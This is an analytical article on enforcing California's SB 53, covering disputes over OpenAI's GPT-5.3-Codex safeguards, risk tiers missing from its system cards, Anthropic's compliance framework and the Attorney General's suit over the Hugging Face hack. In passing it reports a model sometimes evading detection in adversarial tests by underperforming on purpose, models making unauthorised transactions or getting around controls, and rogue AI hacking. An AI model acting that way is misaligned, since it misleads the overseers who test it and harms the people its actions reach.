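OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop a model with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. Refusals and account checks don't serve this purpose, because they are meant to stop people from misusing the model, not to stop the model from misbehaving on its own.

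The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Its main evidence was OpenAI's own safety report on the model. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It also wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

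The accusation relies on SB 53's requirements that a large developer comply with its framework and not mislead people about whether it does.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had used the safety report to clarify the meaning. It added that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy evaluations and the judgement of its own experts. This defence works only if OpenAI is right about both the wording and the model. If the framework requires the safeguards for every model rated "High", this model's level of autonomy doesn't matter.

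Several critics rejected the argument about wording. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that, having read the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it interpreted the disputed wording in the same document it used to justify the launch, when it had an obvious reason to choose the convenient interpretation. It could have amended the framework first, as SB 53 allows.

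The argument about autonomy is harder to judge. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relies on tests of related skills. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason for suspicion, but a model can top a benchmark and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind.

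When a company can't measure an ability properly, it also has to decide whether to treat the model as over the threshold. OpenAI wrote three months later that it had sometimes treated models as over a threshold, "out of an abundance of caution", because it couldn't rule out that they were. It seems to have been less cautious about autonomy in this case, unless it thought its substitute tests were good enough to show that the model was under the threshold.

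The safety report therefore shows that OpenAI rated the model "High" and released it without claiming that its safeguards against misalignment clearly met the standard. The report can't establish what the framework's drafters meant or how autonomous the model was. The drafts of the framework, the full test results and the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would help answer both questions, but outsiders have none of them.

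The charge of misleading the public is weaker. Anyone who read only the introduction could have got the wrong idea, but OpenAI disclosed the problem in the same document, which would help it argue that it acted in good faith.

### The risk tiers missing from three system cards

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. OpenAI names it as the framework that SB 53 requires and also uses it as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it.

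In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring the new document in three launches: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards assigns any of the framework's risk tiers. The Midas Project also said that OpenAI had published no assessment of "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

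The June preview may be covered even if OpenAI gave it only to selected partners, because SB 53 also applies to some private releases.

Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It defines three tiers for loss of control but calls them "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself.

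Other sentences in the framework have no such qualification and are fairly clear promises to assess a model before releasing it. OpenAI says that models covered by the framework go through evaluations before deployment that indicate whether they have reached a new tier. It also says it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's promise to publish is in a separate section on model reporting. There OpenAI says that it documents the results of its assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with the transparency report that California requires. It says that at launch it also publishes "details of these assessments", either in the system card "or in other reporting". OpenAI therefore promises to publish something about its assessments by launch day, but doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers.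 If a system card omits details of the assessments, OpenAI may have published them elsewhere.

SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to publish a summary of the results of assessments they carry out under their frameworks. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier, the tier is the most obvious result to include. If it didn't, it would have to explain why assigning one was not "appropriate and practicable". That explanation would be difficult to give for cyberattack risk, since OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" that it uses to make decisions.

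The omission matters more for some risks than for others. This table compares the framework with what OpenAI published about Astra:

| Risk category | What the higher tiers describe | Closest conclusion in Astra's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tier 2: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Tier 3: help for an expert in creating a new one, or production of a biological threat without human intervention | "High" in biology |
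| Cyberattacks | Tier 2: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Tier 3: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention | "Critical" |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | None |
| Loss of control | Tier 2: expert-level work on long tasks, and reliably avoiding detection. Tier 3: better than the best experts at most complex projects, with evasion that monitoring cannot reliably detect | Test results, but no overall rating |

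For biology, a reader can more or less infer the missing tier, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" in nearly the same words as tier 2. Its definition of "Critical" for cyberattacks also resembles tier 3. A court might still decide that OpenAI broke the law by using the wrong labels, but the public lost little information.

The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence, reporting that in realistic computer tasks Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes OpenAI's finding that the model sometimes escaped detection in adversarial tests by underperforming on purpose.

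Readers can't tell from this evidence which tier applies. A tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to, while a tier 2 model can "reliably" evade detection by several methods. A model that "sometimes" evades detection could belong in either. An improvement over the previous model also doesn't show how much risk remains. The Midas Project is right that OpenAI never gave readers its conclusion, but it goes too far if it means that OpenAI published nothing about the subject.

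OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks and said that the newer framework explains how its practices fit the regulations. This doesn't answer the complaint, because OpenAI chose the newer document as its framework under California's law. An assessment under the Preparedness Framework can therefore replace the required assessment only where the two frameworks cover the same risk. The qualifications in the newer framework would give OpenAI a better defence, particularly for the tiers labelled exploratory.

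The documents don't show whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally, or whether it published the missing assessment somewhere other than the system cards. OpenAI could answer both questions by adding an entry to each card's change log that gives the tier or explains why there isn't one. The possible fines are small for a company of its size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so fines for the three launches would total at most $3 million if a court treated each launch as a single violation.

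### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic separated its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments before OpenAI did. It had endorsed SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was already one of the most detailed safety frameworks in the industry. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it.

Gallagher objects that the compliance framework is much less detailed than Anthropic's other policy. In her account, it defines risk tiers but doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular safeguards when a model reaches them. She argues that this makes the framework too vague to violate, while the state can't enforce the more detailed policy as Anthropic's legal framework. She expects other companies to do the same if even the one with the strongest reputation for safety responds to a binding law by promising less.

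There is a reasonable case for having two documents. If a company could be fined for missing any target it set itself, its lawyers would tell it to set fewer targets. A separate voluntary policy lets the company try stricter rules, change them as it learns, and cover more than the law does. OpenAI gives similar reasons for keeping its two frameworks separate. It says the Preparedness Framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model.

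This defence works best if the legal framework also contains firm rules. If it contains few, readers have little to rely on, because the company is free to ignore its more ambitious policy. A company could answer most of the objection by copying its firmest commitments into the legal framework and leaving out only the experimental ones.

The objection is also less damaging than it first appears. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, by publishing the change with a justification. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also applies to the voluntary policy. A company could violate that ban by advertising a safeguard in a voluntary policy while knowing it had never built it, but probably not by sincerely making a promise and later abandoning it.

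### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under SB 53. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The California Attorney General's first big case against OpenAI over the safety of the company's frontier models grew out of the Hugging Face break-in. The office opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, while continuing to monitor more broadly whether AI companies comply with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). At about the same time, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

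Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

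News accounts of the suit focus on how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about safety. They don't mention the missing risk tiers or the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the case may never resolve either dispute.

Bonta had good reason to look beyond SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody reported anything like that at Hugging Face.

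In the suit, Bonta argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety and security were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument under general consumer law, a developer could face a similar claim over a misleading system card, even if it has technically followed its framework.

The suit also suggests that the state can struggle to get evidence even with subpoenas. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI had said in October that it looked forward to giving his office information, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported, and after the suit it maintained that it had engaged constructively.

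### Enforcing rules that companies write for themselves

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own rules, so a company that writes precise rules takes a bigger legal risk than one that writes vague ones. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation over GPT-5.3-Codex because the Preparedness Framework linked a specific rating to specific safeguards. OpenAI's newer framework leaves more room for judgement, with phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable". Anthropic's compliance framework, if Gallagher describes it fairly, contains even fewer commitments the company could break. She concludes that companies writing their own rules will end up with the weakest ones. The law does give them an incentive to do so, but the evidence that they will is still thin, since it comes from a few documents and a law less than a year old, and both companies have kept their more detailed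 voluntary policies.

Independent audits would solve only part of the problem. An auditor could have found out whether OpenAI had assigned Astra a tier and read what the Safety Advisory Group wrote about GPT-5.3-Codex. But Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework is so easy to follow.

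She would rather have somebody else write the standards. In American accounting, an independent non-profit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for companies' accounts, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would choose the results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

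The policy writer Dean Ball disagrees, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. OpenAI's difficulty in measuring autonomy supports his argument, because a legislator who wrote a test for it into law in 2025 would probably have chosen a bad one. But Ball's argument applies to the technical content of the rules. It doesn't justify letting a company interpret an unclear rule on launch day or leave readers to guess which tier a model has reached.

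California could let companies choose their thresholds but set strict rules for applying them. It could require a company to finalize the wording of its framework before starting a model's final tests. The company would then have to state in the launch report, for every risk in the framework, which threshold the model had reached and which safeguards that triggered. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to settle what its cyber safeguards meant before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, and anyone could have seen on the day Astra launched whether its loss-of-control tier was missing.
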